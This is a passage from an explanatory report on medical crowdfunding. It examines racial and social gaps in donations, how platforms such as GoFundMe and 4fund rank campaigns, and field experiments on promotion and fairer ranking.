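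The racial gaps in total money raised were large. For a campaign with a $15,000 goal in Seattle, the thesis's model predicts $9,708 for a White man, $6,389 for a Black man and $6,322 for a Hispanic man. The totals for the Black and Hispanic men are about a third lower. The model adjusts for the goal, the organizer's number of Facebook friends and whether the patient is a child. (The thesis also includes a figure of less than 60% of what White beneficiaries receive for these groups, which does not match the model.) Gender made no clear difference.

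Adjusting for the fundraising goal may hide some of the disadvantage. Kenworthy and colleagues, who also interviewed people who crowdfund, report that organizers set goals by what they think is reasonable to ask for. If Black organizers ask for less because their friends have less money, comparing campaigns with equal goals leaves out part of the effect of having poorer friends.

The table lists Igra's estimates alongside the earlier ones. All the figures compare Black people with White people, except those from Saleh and colleagues, which compare Black people with everyone else.

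| Study | How race was coded | Average gift | Number of gifts | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy and colleagues | Three raters | $22 less | 6% fewer, very uncertain | No estimate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Software, from photographs | 15% less | No reliable gap (White people against all others) | No estimate |
| Machado and colleagues | Software, from organizers' names and zip codes | No reliable gap | Median of 29 against 34 | 15% less |
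| Saleh and colleagues | Two reviewers | No estimate | Held constant | 11.5% less |
| Igra | Two raters | 27% less | 13% fewer | 34% less |

Igra's main test compares how often people share a campaign, which is free, with how much they donate. If people thought Black patients less deserving, they should both share those patients' campaigns less often and give less. If they gave less only because they had less money, they should share those campaigns as often as other patients' campaigns.

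Igra found no reliable difference in sharing by race. Organizers for Black beneficiaries had more Facebook friends than other organizers, so they did not lack an online audience. But among campaigns with the same number of shares, Black beneficiaries received 13% fewer gifts than White ones, and Hispanic beneficiaries about 25% fewer. When Igra accounted for an estimate of how incomes in the beneficiary's racial group and zip code compared with incomes in the whole city, the shortfall for Black beneficiaries fell to about 7%, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The shortfall for Hispanic beneficiaries was still about 22%, which Igra could not explain.

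### What income leaves unexplained

Income explained much less of the gap in gift size. The average gift to a Black beneficiary was about 27% smaller than the average gift to a White one before Igra adjusted for the local income estimate for each racial group, and about 23% smaller afterwards. He calculated that the estimate explained 18.8% of the gap.

The remaining gap might come from discrimination or from poor measurement of how much money donors have. Igra had data on the typical income in an area, but not on what a patient's friends earned or owned. He notes that middle-class Black and Hispanic families are more likely than middle-class White families to have poor people in their close social networks, so a zip code's average income tends to overstate what their friends can give. In his model, the link between local income and donations was also fairly weak. Doubling a city's median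 income from El Paso's $44,400 raised the predicted total for a typical campaign by only 26%, from $5,380 to $6,763. If the model underestimates that link because city averages are a crude measure of donors' money, it also underestimates how much of the racial gap is due to money.

Igra also looked at individual donations and estimated each donor's race. Every group of donors, including those who were probably Black, gave the largest gifts to White beneficiaries and the smallest to Black beneficiaries. After controlling for the donor's likely race and local incomes, gifts to Black beneficiaries were about 19% smaller than gifts to White ones. This is the best evidence in the thesis that having poorer friends does not fully explain why Black beneficiaries receive less.

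This evidence still does not show prejudice. People give more to those they are close to, and a White donor may well be a relative of a White patient but is more likely to be a colleague or neighbor of a Black patient. Surnames are also an unreliable sign of whether a donor is Black. On average, only 32% of the people who share a Black American's surname are Black.

The cancer study offers another clue, which is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that the racial gap in average gifts was smaller in counties with a larger White population. Their estimate for the difference between White people and everyone else is

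gap in average gift = $15.34 − $9.92 × White share of the county's population

The gap is therefore about $12 in a county that is 30% White and about $6 in one that is 90% White. Patients of color in mostly White counties may have more friends and neighbors with money to give, which would support the network argument. Zhang and colleagues also mention research that found White people in more diverse areas feel more threatened and hold more negative views of other groups. Like the network argument, this predicts a smaller gap in mostly White counties.

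Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding race could reduce the disparities. They compared their main sample with 50,000 cancer campaigns that had no person on the cover. Campaigns that pictured a person of color received gifts about $3 smaller on average than these, and fewer of them reached their goal. But they also received about seven more gifts on average. Seven gifts of nearly $80 add up to almost $560, while $3 off each of some 50 gifts comes to about $150, so a patient who hid their race this way might raise less money. Organizers chose their own pictures, and the two sets of campaigns may have differed in other ways.

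Other researchers tested whether a more personal story helps by counting humanizing details, which present the patient as an individual. Campaigns with more of these details received more donations, but the racial gaps among them were no smaller. For men of color, more humanizing details were linked to fewer donations, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The same researchers found that people shared campaigns for beneficiaries of color less than campaigns for White beneficiaries, which explained part of the gap in donations. This contradicts Igra's result, and by his reasoning unequal sharing would suggest discrimination. Beneficiaries of color may also have had fewer contacts to share their campaigns. Without view counts, or any record of how well donors knew the patient, researchers can't say how much of the racial gap comes from prejudice.

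### Family status and education in China

Chinese studies show that social position also affects donations. In one study summarized by Cai and colleagues, Cheng and Ren found that an increase of one standard deviation in socioeconomic status was associated with 31.1% more money, 22.8% more gifts and 17.1% more shares. These figures imply that the average gift was only about 7% larger, so most of the extra money came from having more donors.

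Relatives seem to matter most to a campaign's success. Yang and colleagues, also in the review, studied campaigns on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and found that kinship ties had the strongest effect, followed by ties to friends, colleagues and former classmates. Neighbors and other weak ties added little. Men and women did not differ significantly in how much they gained from their connections.

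In a study of 50,000 campaigns on Waterdrop's platform, Zheng and Jiang found that campaigns that were shared more raised a smaller percentage of their goal. They suggest that some people share a campaign instead of donating. Similarly, Igra found that people in the United States shared campaigns more in poorer cities. The same number of shares may therefore raise much less money for a patient whose friends are poor.

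Education has one of the largest effects in the review. Zheng and colleagues found that Chinese patients with a college education raised 88.1% more than those without. Graduates' social networks may explain this at least as well as a belief among donors that graduates are more deserving. Graduates had more school contacts willing to vouch for them and share the campaign. They also attracted more donors but had a smaller median gift, which is consistent with many donors being acquaintances rather than close friends. Graduates also wrote more detailed stories, which may have persuaded people who did not know them.

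## What platforms disclose about ranking and promotion

GoFundMe names some factors that may affect the order in which visitors see campaigns, but its terms and privacy notice don't explain how it combines them or what the ranking is meant to achieve. 4fund, a European fundraising site, publishes its sort orders in enough detail for anyone to work out which campaign comes first.

### The factors GoFundMe names

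GoFundMe added a clause about ranking to its terms in the middle of 2025. The terms that GoFundMe (2025) issued on May 6 describe its services without mentioning ranking. The Australian terms that GoFundMe issued on September 9 include the clause, and GoFundMe used the same words in its Canadian terms of October 31. When someone searches or browses, the order of results may depend on factors such as:

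- the visitor's location
- contacts the visitor has shared with GoFundMe
- the campaign's category, or a cause that GoFundMe infers the visitor cares about
- how close the campaign is to its goal
- how recently it received a donation

GoFundMe's *Our Privacy Notice* (2026) has a similar list, which covers a user's personal feed as well as search results. It adds the other users a visitor interacts with, and explains that GoFundMe guesses a visitor's interests from the campaigns and nonprofits they have donated to, pinned or saved, the causes they have chosen, and the people they follow or message. GoFundMe updated the June notice in August 2026, but a line-by-line comparison in toolongdidntread's *Privacy Notice* (2026) shows no change to this passage.

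The list has no weights, and the words "such as" leave room for other factors. GoFundMe also doesn't say what the ranking is meant to maximize, which can matter more than the inputs. Suppose 1,000 visitors see two campaigns. Eighty click on the first and four of them donate, while 40 click on the second and eight donate. Ranking by expected clicks would put the first campaign on top, and ranking by expected donations would put the second there, even if both rankings used the same five factors.

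The ranking factors GoFundMe discloses do not include medical need, such as how severe an illness is, how soon a patient needs treatment, or how the bill compares with the family's income.

### Which campaigns these factors would favor

Ranking by the latest donation favors campaigns that receive many gifts, and a campaign with no donations has no latest gift to rank by. If gifts arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, the average time since the latest one is 1/r days. That is about an hour for a campaign with 24 gifts a day and ten days for a campaign with one gift every ten days. Campaigns in the least deprived American counties receive about 40% more gifts than those in the most deprived, according to Doerstling's estimates, so over the same period the average time since their latest gift would be almost 30% shorter.

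Favoring campaigns that are close to their goal helps organizers who ask for less. GoFundMe does not say whether it measures closeness by the percentage raised or the dollars remaining, but a lower goal would help Ruth either way.

Location and contacts don't depend on a campaign's past success, so ranking by them could show a struggling campaign to people with some reason to care about it. It also tends to reproduce differences between patients' networks, because a poor patient's neighbors and acquaintances usually have less to give. Without knowing the weight given to each factor, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the overall order favors successful campaigns more than a list of the newest ones would.

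### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their *recommender systems*, the software that selects or orders what users see. Platforms must state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change those parameters. They must also identify the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance.

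GoFundMe's clause is the kind of disclosure that Article 27 requires, though it does not cite the act. GoFundMe calls the factors "parameters", the law's own term, and tells visitors that they can use filters to influence the results. The clause is weakest on the parameters' relative importance, explaining only that they help personalize the site and make it easier to find campaigns a visitor may care about. Dana could not learn from this whether a new $10 gift or a lower goal would do more for Ruth's position. It is for regulators to decide whether the explanation is good enough. The act has applied to platforms of this kind since February 2024, but GoFundMe's March 2025 terms, which also covered European users, had no ranking clause.

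The act's strictest rules apply only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks of their algorithms, give approved researchers access to data and pay for an annual audit, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. GoFundMe's *Transparency Center* puts the company's EU audience at about 11.6 million a month, so researchers cannot use these rules to obtain its ranking data.

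The front page of the Transparency Center links to pages on reporting a campaign, reviews, holds, appeals and government requests, and to GoFundMe's *EU DSA Transparency Report 2025*, which covers moderation. It doesn't link to any page on ranking, so someone who wants to know how campaigns are ordered would have to find the clause in the terms.

### Search tools, tests and hiring

The best-known figure on GoFundMe's search comes from Algolia, which sells it the software. In *World's largest fundraising platform, GoFundMe, expands investment in search* (2022), Algolia announced that new features had increased conversion rates by 15% and led to more donations. GoFundMe had added instant search results, suggested search terms and tools for A/B tests. Algolia had also helped it build category pages for browsing and a front-page carousel of new campaigns.

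A 15% increase may be small in absolute terms. If 200 of every 10,000 people who searched donated before the change, 230 would donate after it. Algolia did not give the starting rate, define a conversion or say how long it measured the effect. It did not say whether the 15% came from an A/B test or from comparing the months before and after the change. In a before-and-after comparison, donations prompted by a disaster in the news could be mistaken for an effect of the software.

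Even if the software caused the whole increase, a better ranking rule may have had little to do with it. GoFundMe's Bryan Sim told Algolia that many people who search the site are looking for a particular campaign they heard about from the news, social media or a friend, and remember only a name, a place or some detail of the cause. Better search helps these people donate to campaigns they already knew about. The order of results matters more to someone who browses a category with no campaign in mind. At the time, GoFundMe planned to start using Algolia's ranking feature for people browsing campaigns. The carousel might have helped organizers with small audiences, but Algolia did not publish a separate result for it or report whether the extra donations went to a few campaigns or to many.

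GoFundMe's terms permit A/B tests, which the company could use to compare two ranking rules. The tests could show which rule raises more money and which spreads it across more campaigns, if the company measures both. The only purposes the terms state are evaluating and improving the services and the company's "performance".

GoFundMe's job advertisements give a little more detail about what its engineers measure. *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* describes a role helping to build the "next generation" of systems for search, recommendation and personalization. Its examples of metrics are relevance, ranking quality, coverage and diversity, engagement, and long-term user value. *Coverage* usually means the share of all available items that a system ever recommends, so tracking it would show if most campaigns were never recommended. *Senior Search Engineer* describes similar work without naming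 the metrics. Both advertisements are undated, but they cite more than $40 billion in donations, a total that GoFundMe passed in May 2025.

The advertisements show that GoFundMe is investing in trained ranking models and that at least one team has considered diversity as a measure, but not what the company does when a change raises engagement and lowers coverage.

### 4fund's sort orders

4fund's *Content display and searching policy* explains the seven orders in which visitors can sort the site's catalogue. A campaign appears there only if its organizer has verified the account, written a description and left the listing option on.

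| Sort order | What comes first | Campaigns it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Popular Today | Most money donated in the last 24 hours | Those with a burst of giving or one very large gift |
| Most Funds | Highest total raised | Those that have already succeeded |
| Least Funds | Lowest total raised | Those with few or no donations |
| Newest | Latest creation date | Those just starting |
| Oldest | Earliest creation date | Those that have been open longest |
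| Ending Soon | Least time remaining | Those near their deadline |
| Based on Latest Updates | Most recent update | Those whose organizers post often |

4fund says the only other criterion it applies to these results is the creation date, which it uses to break ties. It does not say which order visitors see by default, which matters because many people never change default settings.

"Popular Today" ranks campaigns by how much money each has received over the past day. A campaign that raised $50,000 last month but nothing in the past 24 hours ranks below one that received $20 this morning. This gives new campaigns a better chance than "Most Funds", where a campaign that raised a lot long ago can stay near the top indefinitely.

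It still favors organizers whose friends can give a lot at once. Suppose Ruth and another patient, Luis, start campaigns on the same day. Ruth's friends give $600 on the first day and Luis's friends give $300, so Ruth's campaign ranks first and Luis's second. After that, each group of friends gives $100 a day, while strangers give $200 a day to the top campaign and $50 to the next. Ruth now receives $300 a day and Luis $150, so Ruth stays on top even though their friends now give equally. Over the next six days, strangers give Ruth $1,200 and Luis $300, which adds $900 to her first-day lead of $300.

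A single large gift could reverse the order. If an uncle gave Luis $500, Luis would move to the top and start receiving the strangers' $200 a day. Because 4fund counts money and not donors, that one gift counts for more than 20 gifts of $20. Patients with wealthier friends are more likely to receive such gifts.

Campaigns with no donations in the past day tie at zero and rank below every campaign that received any. Visitors who want to help them can choose "Least Funds". GoFundMe's help page for donors describes filters for a campaign's purpose, nearby campaigns and campaigns close to their goal, but it doesn't mention one for campaigns that have received little.

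### Staff picks, paid highlights and publicity

4fund's staff also pick campaigns for the homepage, in a category called "Extraordinary Fundraisers". They look for campaigns whose purpose they consider interesting, unique or particularly worthy, and they decide where each one appears and for how long. A campaign must have a photograph, be open to donations and meet the requirements for the catalogue. 4fund does not accept payment for these places.

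Organizers can pay for other kinds of promotion on 4fund, though paying does not give them priority in the ordinary catalogue. Visitors can choose to browse only promoted campaigns, and that list starts with those whose organizers have bought additional highlights. Families with money to spend can therefore buy exposure that others cannot afford. The policy does not list the prices.

On GoFundMe, an algorithm groups campaigns for the same cause or event on "Community" pages. According to GoFundMe, organizers don't have to ask to be included. They can leave by switching off the setting that lets people find their campaign "in search and discovery". The setting's name suggests that leaving a Community also means giving up the site's other ways of reaching donors who are strangers.

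GoFundMe also promotes selected campaigns beyond its own site. Under its privacy notice, it can give journalists an organizer's or beneficiary's details, with that person's consent, to publicize the campaign. The company gets contact details for journalists and influencers from the media databases Cision and Muck Rack. Its terms let it use organizers' text and pictures in its marketing without paying the organizers. None of these passages explains how staff choose which patients to publicize.

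In an interview with Amy Costello around 2021 for the Nonprofit Quarterly podcast *Tiny Spark*, Nora Kenworthy recalled that GoFundMe itself had started seven or eight of the 50 campaigns that raised the most in her pandemic study with Igra. Many others in the top 50 had close ties to celebrities, investors or philanthropists.

### What researchers see from outside

Kenworthy told Costello that visitors to GoFundMe can't see many campaigns. The site shows them the top performers and sometimes campaigns nearby. She doubted that they often come across the 43% of campaigns in her pandemic data that had received nothing. She had not asked GoFundMe how it decides what to show, and said this was very hard to find out without the company's internal data.

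The sociologists Lukk and Schneiderhan reached a similar conclusion after analyzing nearly 2 million GoFundMe campaigns, interviewing 50 people in depth and surveying more than 600 crowdfunding users. They say a recommendation system displays the most successful campaigns prominently and leaves the rest to be found through search. They found that the top 5% of campaigns received about half of all the money. GoFundMe called their book, *GoFailMe*, "rife with misconceptions" and said it was always improving its product so that more organizers would do better. In its reply, the company did not explain how it recommends campaigns.

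These descriptions fit GoFundMe's own list, which includes location and recent donations. But finding successful campaigns on a page does not show that the page made them successful, because a campaign with $38,000 may have raised nearly all of it through friends and local news coverage before GoFundMe featured it.

The campaigns on GoFundMe's Discover page may change slowly. In 2019, Saleh and colleagues copied 3,000 campaigns from the page and another 3,000 a month later, but only 3,396 of these were different campaigns. Unless they discarded many for other reasons, about 2,600 of the first 3,000 were still on the page a month later. GoFundMe may have used a different rule for the page then.

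### How ranking distorts samples

Studies that collect campaigns from a ranked page overstate what a typical patient raises and can understate the gaps between groups. Suppose five White patients raise $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $10,000, and five Black patients each raise 30% less than their White counterpart. The averages are $4,000 and $2,800. If the site displays only campaigns that have raised more than $2,500, a researcher will find three White patients with an average of $5,667 and two Black patients with an average of $4,900. The gap in the sample is about 14%, less than half the real one, because the cutoff excludes the three Black patients who raised the least but only two of the White patients.

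This may partly explain why Saleh and colleagues found an American gap of only 3.7%. They also adjusted for the number of donors, which may have made the gap smaller.

Personalized results also make ranking harder to study. GoFundMe estimates a visitor's location from their IP address and recommends nearby campaigns, so researchers in Seattle and Mississippi may see different campaigns on the same page. The results could also differ for an account with a history of donations.

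Doerstling's team avoided most of these problems by taking pages in random order from the sitemap, which does not depend on what the site recommends to visitors. Kenworthy and colleagues searched every American zip code, which at least kept a few places from dominating the sample. Within a zip code, the order of results could still affect which campaigns were sampled if GoFundMe returned only part of a long list.

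### Organizers whose campaigns nobody found

One person whose medical campaign received no donations told Lukk and Schneiderhan that it was like "shouting into that well of sadness, hoping people will see and hear you." Kenworthy, who also spoke to people who had raised nothing, described it to Costello as a very public experience of denial and shame. Many felt that others had judged them unworthy of help.

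*Like a Grinding Stone*, an article in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly*, analyzes how crowdfunding platforms work and pairs accounts from people whose campaigns went very differently. It concludes that inequality is central to this marketplace and that the platforms' design hides it.

Interviews are good evidence of how people feel when their campaigns fail, but they can't establish why the campaigns failed. The person who felt unheard may have had almost no visitors, or many visitors who decided not to give. A platform can begin to separate these explanations by promoting some campaigns at random, as Qingsongchou did, and comparing their donations with those of campaigns it didn't promote.

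## Experiments that changed which campaigns donors saw

Scraped data can show that prominent campaigns raise more, but not how much of the difference comes from their prominence. Suppose that without promotion, 50 appealing campaigns on a site would raise $3,000 each and the other 50 would raise $1,000 each. A place on the front page adds $500 to any campaign. If the site promotes the 50 appealing campaigns, a researcher who scrapes it will find an average of $3,500 for the promoted group and $1,000 for the rest. The difference is $2,500, five times the real effect. Adjusting for illness, goal and length of story would remove some of the error, but scraped data can't include everything that attracts donors, such as how well liked the patient is.

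If the site instead picks 50 campaigns at random, each group will contain about 25 appealing ones. Both groups would average $2,000 without promotion. Promotion raises one group's average to $2,500, so the difference between the groups is the correct $500. The researcher doesn't need to know which campaigns are appealing, or why.

Even when campaigns are promoted at random, comparing them with unpromoted campaigns can overstate the effect of promotion, because some donations may shift from one group to the other. Suppose half the campaigns on a site are promoted, and campaigns would average $2,000 without any promotion. Each promoted campaign raises an extra $500, of which $200 comes from donors who would otherwise have given to an unpromoted one. Promoted campaigns then average $2,500 and unpromoted campaigns $1,800. The measured difference is $700, although each promoted campaign gained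 only $500 and each promotion brought only $300 of new money to the site.

### Random promotion on Qingsongchou

Qingsongchou randomly assigns when a campaign appears on its front page and where it ranks there. In *Fair Ranking Design for Medical Crowdfunding*, Huang, Huang and Zheng (2026) used this policy to study whether campaigns by people with few social connections raise less because strangers don't know about them or because strangers prefer other campaigns. A better ranking rule could help a lot with the first problem but much less with the second.

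When campaigns reach the front page in random order, researchers can compare those featured today with those still waiting, since only chance decided which went first. Random ranking allows the same comparison between positions. If campaigns in first place receive more than those in eighth, their stories or photographs can't be the reason, because these are equally good on average in both positions.

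Front-page promotion increased donations by 257%, so a campaign that would have received RMB 1,000 without promotion would receive RMB 3,570 with it.

A campaign's final total could rise by much less than 257%, depending on how long the promotion lasts. Suppose a campaign raises RMB 10,000 in 30 days, or about RMB 333 a day, and spends one day on the front page. If the 257% increase applies only to that day, the campaign gains about RMB 857, and its total rises by less than 9%. The paper's abstract does not state what period the 257% covers, the sample size or the margin of error. It also does not specify whether "donations" means the amount of money or the number of gifts.

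Most of the increase came from unconnected donors, as expected if promotion works by making campaigns more visible, since friends usually don't need the front page to find a campaign. If friends' gifts had risen just as much, something else would probably have changed too, such as organizers sharing their campaigns more after seeing them promoted.

Donations from strangers alone must then increase by more than 257%. Suppose a campaign raises RMB 1,000 before promotion, with RMB 800 from friends and RMB 200 from strangers. If promotion doesn't change what friends give, strangers must give RMB 2,770, almost 14 times as much as before, to bring the total to RMB 3,570.

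This is good evidence that many strangers are willing to help patients they would not otherwise have found. It does not show that they are as willing to help a patient with few connections as one with many, because the average effect of promotion could be large even if nearly all the extra money went to well-connected patients. To find out what would happen under a different ranking rule, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what donors notice and what they prefer.

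### How many campaigns donors consider

In a model of *limited consideration*, donors choose only among the few campaigns they notice. Economists often assume instead that people choose the best of all the options available, which would require a donor on a site with thousands of campaigns to read thousands of stories.

Such a model has two steps. A donor first notices some of the campaigns, usually starting from the top of the list. The donor then compares those campaigns with each other, and with giving nothing, and picks the most attractive option. The chance that someone gives to a particular campaign is

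P(gives to campaign j) = sum over k of [share of people who consider the top k campaigns × P(chooses j from those k)]

A campaign in seventh place gets nothing from people who consider only the top six, however good it is.

Huang and colleagues estimate that 64% of donors consider at most the top four campaigns. If donors work down from the top, at most 36% consider the campaign in fifth place. The 64% includes donors who stop before the fourth campaign, so first place may also be worth much more than fourth.

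As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 people visit a page that lists ten equally appealing campaigns. Of these people, 6,400 consider exactly four campaigns and 3,600 consider all ten. A common model of how they then choose gives each option a weight for its appeal. The chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the options considered. Here, each campaign has a weight of 1 and donating nothing has a weight of 96.

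- A visitor who considers four campaigns gives to each with probability 1/100, which produces 64 gifts for each of the top four.
- A visitor who considers all ten gives to each with probability 1/106, which produces about 34 gifts for every campaign on the page.

The top four campaigns therefore receive about 98 gifts each, and the other six receive 34 each. The fourth campaign gets nearly three times as many gifts as the fifth, although visitors like them equally. Someone who scraped this page might conclude that donors strongly preferred the top four.

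Random ranking lets the model separate whether donors notice a campaign from whether they want to support it. If campaigns of a certain kind do well near the top but badly further down, donors are overlooking them in the lower positions. If they do badly even in first place, donors probably don't want to support them.

Rank may also affect donations because visitors don't know that the order is random and take a high position as a sign that the platform has checked the case or considers it urgent. They would then notice the lower campaigns but trust them less. Random assignment still measures the overall effect of a high position correctly, but it can't by itself separate the effect of being noticed from that of seeming recommended. The difference would matter if Qingsongchou announced that it was moving campaigns up because their organizers had few friends.

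### Simulating other ranking rules

Once researchers have used a model to estimate donors' attention and taste, they can predict what would happen under a ranking rule the platform has never tried. They sort the same campaigns in a new order, recalculate which ones each donor would notice and support, and add up the predicted donations.

Huang and colleagues simulated *equality-oriented ranking*, which moves up campaigns whose organizers have few social connections. In the simulation, this ranking meaningfully reduced inequality in donations and lowered the platform's revenue only slightly. The abstract includes no figures for either effect and no description of how inequality was measured.

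An example shows how the cost can be small. Suppose two patients, Mei and Bo, compete for the top position. Mei's friends give her RMB 20,000 and Bo's friends give him RMB 5,000, whatever the order. Strangers would give Mei RMB 10,000 if she is first and RMB 3,000 if she is second. They like Bo's campaign slightly less, and would give him RMB 9,000 if he is first and RMB 2,700 if he is second.

| | Mei receives | Bo receives | Total |
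|---|---|---|---|
| Mei first | RMB 30,000 | RMB 7,700 | RMB 37,700 |
| Bo first | RMB 23,000 | RMB 14,000 | RMB 37,000 |

Putting Bo first reduces total donations by less than 2% and nearly doubles what he receives. Mei then raises about 1.6 times as much as Bo, down from almost four times as much. Total donations fall so little because strangers like the two campaigns almost equally. If they would give Bo only RMB 5,000 when he is listed first and RMB 1,500 when he is listed second, the same change would reduce total donations by almost 10%. A small reduction in the simulations therefore suggests that strangers don't find campaigns by poorly connected people much less appealing.

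The other rule in the simulations maximizes *donor surplus*, which is the value donors place on making their gifts, minus what the gifts cost them. If a visitor gives $50 and would have paid up to $70 for the satisfaction of giving it, her surplus is $20. Donor surplus leaves out the benefit to patients, so her gift counts the same whether the patient can't afford an operation or has already covered the bill.

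Ranking for donor surplus significantly increased both revenue and inequality. This is probably because people who look at only a few campaigns are more likely to give if those are the ones they would most like to support, and the same popular campaigns then get most of the attention. A platform that adopts equality-oriented ranking gives up little of its existing revenue, but it also forgoes the extra revenue it could earn by ranking for donor surplus.

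The predictions are less certain than the 257% estimate because they depend on the model. A simulation of this kind usually holds people's tastes and attention fixed, but visitors who found the front page less appealing might scroll further or come back less often. Also, if Qingsongchou measured social connections by counting shares, some organizers might share less to move up and lose gifts from friends.

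The paper may also change. Huang (2026) lists it in a CV as "Reject and Resubmit" at *Marketing Science*, which means the journal rejected the submitted version but invited the researchers to submit a revision.

### Fairer rankings on other sites

VolunteerMatch, a website that connects volunteers with organizations, has tested a more equal ranking on real users. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* reports that the original ranking, which aimed to maximize total connections, repeatedly put the same few opportunities at the top. Daniela Saban of Stanford and her colleagues designed a replacement called SmartSort, which moves an opportunity down the list as soon as it attracts some interest.

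Two large field experiments tested SmartSort in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California. Stanford University (2026) reports that the number of opportunities that received at least one response rose by 8%, with no significant fall in the total number of matches.

The result supports the prediction that a platform can spread attention more evenly with little loss. SmartSort is also easier to apply than a rule based on social connections, because it only requires data on which listings have already attracted interest. But a food bank that needs five volunteers on Saturday gains little from a fiftieth applicant, so it loses almost nothing if some applicants are sent elsewhere, whereas a patient with a $60,000 bill can use the fiftieth donation as much as the fifth. The 8% also counts opportunities with any response, which for a medical campaign could mean a single $5 gift.

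Experiments on DonorsChoose, where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies, are closer to medical crowdfunding because they involve money. Mota, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Desiderata for Online Altruism*, built a copy of the site that showed its current projects. They randomly assigned 150 paid participants to three versions, 50 to each. One group saw the normal site, which listed the most urgent projects first. Another saw projects from the poorest schools first. The third saw the normal order, but each listing showed how poor the school was.

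Each participant had a virtual $100 to donate and received a bonus of one cent for every virtual dollar they kept. For every virtual dollar donated, the researchers gave one cent to the chosen campaign on the real site.

The schools in the highest poverty category had about 56% of the available projects. They received 18% of donations under the normal order and about 82% when they were listed first. Participants could sort the list differently, but only 3% of those who saw the normal order and 4% of those who saw the poorest schools first did so. The average participant donated $77.70 under the normal order and $85.90 when the poorest schools came first.

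Showing the poverty level without changing the order also shifted donations toward poorer schools, and the average donation in that group was $87.70. Many participants apparently cared about poverty but did not open the project pages where the normal site displayed it. A medical platform could similarly list how much of a bill insurance leaves unpaid, though it would first have to verify the figure.

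The jump from 18% to 82% is probably much larger than real donors would produce. Mota and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew they were in a study and were not spending their own money, apart from the small bonus. The participants also had no particular teacher in mind, so they naturally started from the list. Real donors often come through a link from a teacher they know, and a much higher share do so in wealthier districts.

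The effect was smaller in a simulation that used DonorsChoose's actual ranking code. When Prasad Vana of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business and Anja Lambrecht of London Business School removed the parts of the code that favor poor schools, contributions to those schools fell by 12.98 percentage points, according to the Tuck School of Business article *Could Algorithms Create a Win-Win for Both Society and Crowdfunding Platforms?*. Doubling the strength of those parts increased contributions very little, so the site's ranking already seemed to help poor schools almost as much as ranking could.

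Vana and Lambrecht also found no conflict between helping poor schools and the site's financial goal. DonorsChoose earns money only when a project is fully funded, and its code favors projects that are likely to be. Switching that preference on or off did not significantly change the share of money that went to poor schools. On Qingsongchou, by contrast, the ranking that raised revenue also raised inequality. One reason for the difference may be that a classroom project is for a fixed list of supplies and stops collecting once it is fully funded. Another project can then take its place, whereas a popular medical campaign can keep collecting.

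### When a campaign receives its first donation by chance

Promotion can affect a campaign even after the promotion ends if early gifts attract later ones. Strangers who see a page with no donations may think nobody trusts the organizer, and so may not give either. Scraped data can't show whether this happens, because better campaigns may attract more donations both early and late.

In a 2014 paper, Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors tested whether early donations attract later ones. They picked 200 new, unfunded projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site mostly for creative work, and donated a percentage of the goal to 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the projects they supported, 70% later received money from at least one other person, compared with 39% of the others (Healy, 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). The supported projects received an average of 2.49 later donations,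 excluding the researchers' own, and the others received 1.11, so each initial donation led to about 1.4 more on average.

In a further test, the team varied the size of the head start among projects with goals of up to $5,000.

| Donations from the researchers | Share of projects that later received money from someone else |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One donor, 1% of the goal | 74% |
| Four donors, 4% of the goal in total | 87% |

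The first donation made a large difference, though on a $5,000 project it would have been only $50. The next three together added 13 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The researchers found similar effects outside crowdfunding. On Epinions, a product review site, they rated randomly chosen reviews "very helpful". Over two weeks, these reviews received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for similar reviews the researchers had left alone. They concluded that arbitrary early advantages create lasting differences between people of similar merit. But because extra help had a diminishing effect, they doubted that this process alone could produce extreme inequality.

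The effect is stronger in some settings than in others. In 2014 the team also gave a dozen signatures each to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org and found no significant effect. *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior* reports a later test by van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of starting signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted more afterwards, but the effect was small. The effect may be weaker for petitions because a dozen extra signatures change how a petition looks less than a first donation changes how a crowdfunding page looks.

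The Kickstarter result matters most for medical campaigns that have received nothing, which made up about a third of the 2020 campaigns in Kenworthy and Igra's data. A small first gift could help one of these more than it would help a campaign with 50 donors. But the effect could be weaker than on Kickstarter, where backers usually expect a reward, such as a copy of an album, and may take earlier support as evidence that the project will succeed. People who give to a sick person are not buying anything, and might even prefer to help a patient whom others have overlooked.

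The first gift may also have worked partly by raising the project's rank. If a site moves campaigns up when they receive money, as GoFundMe may, a donation makes a project more credible and more visible. The Kickstarter experiment did not separate these effects. Qingsongchou ranks campaigns randomly, so a first gift there could still reassure later visitors but would not improve the campaign's position.

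### Would the results be the same elsewhere?

The 257% increase is unlikely to be the same on other platforms, even if the effects there go in the same direction, because it depends on how much campaigns receive without promotion. If a place on the front page brings in RMB 1,000 from strangers, donations rise by 257% for a campaign that would otherwise have received RMB 389, but by 50% for one that would have received RMB 2,000. Most Chinese platforms collect donations through the organizer's own social network, according to *How Medical Crowdfunding Helps People?* (2020), a study of Waterdrop's platform. The same promotion could produce a smaller percentage increase on a site where strangers already give more.

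The effect of reordering campaigns also depends on how many people browse. Many people who search GoFundMe are looking for a campaign they have already heard about, so a new order on the front page won't affect them much. No platform could give every patient a 257% increase, because only a few campaigns can be at the top at once.

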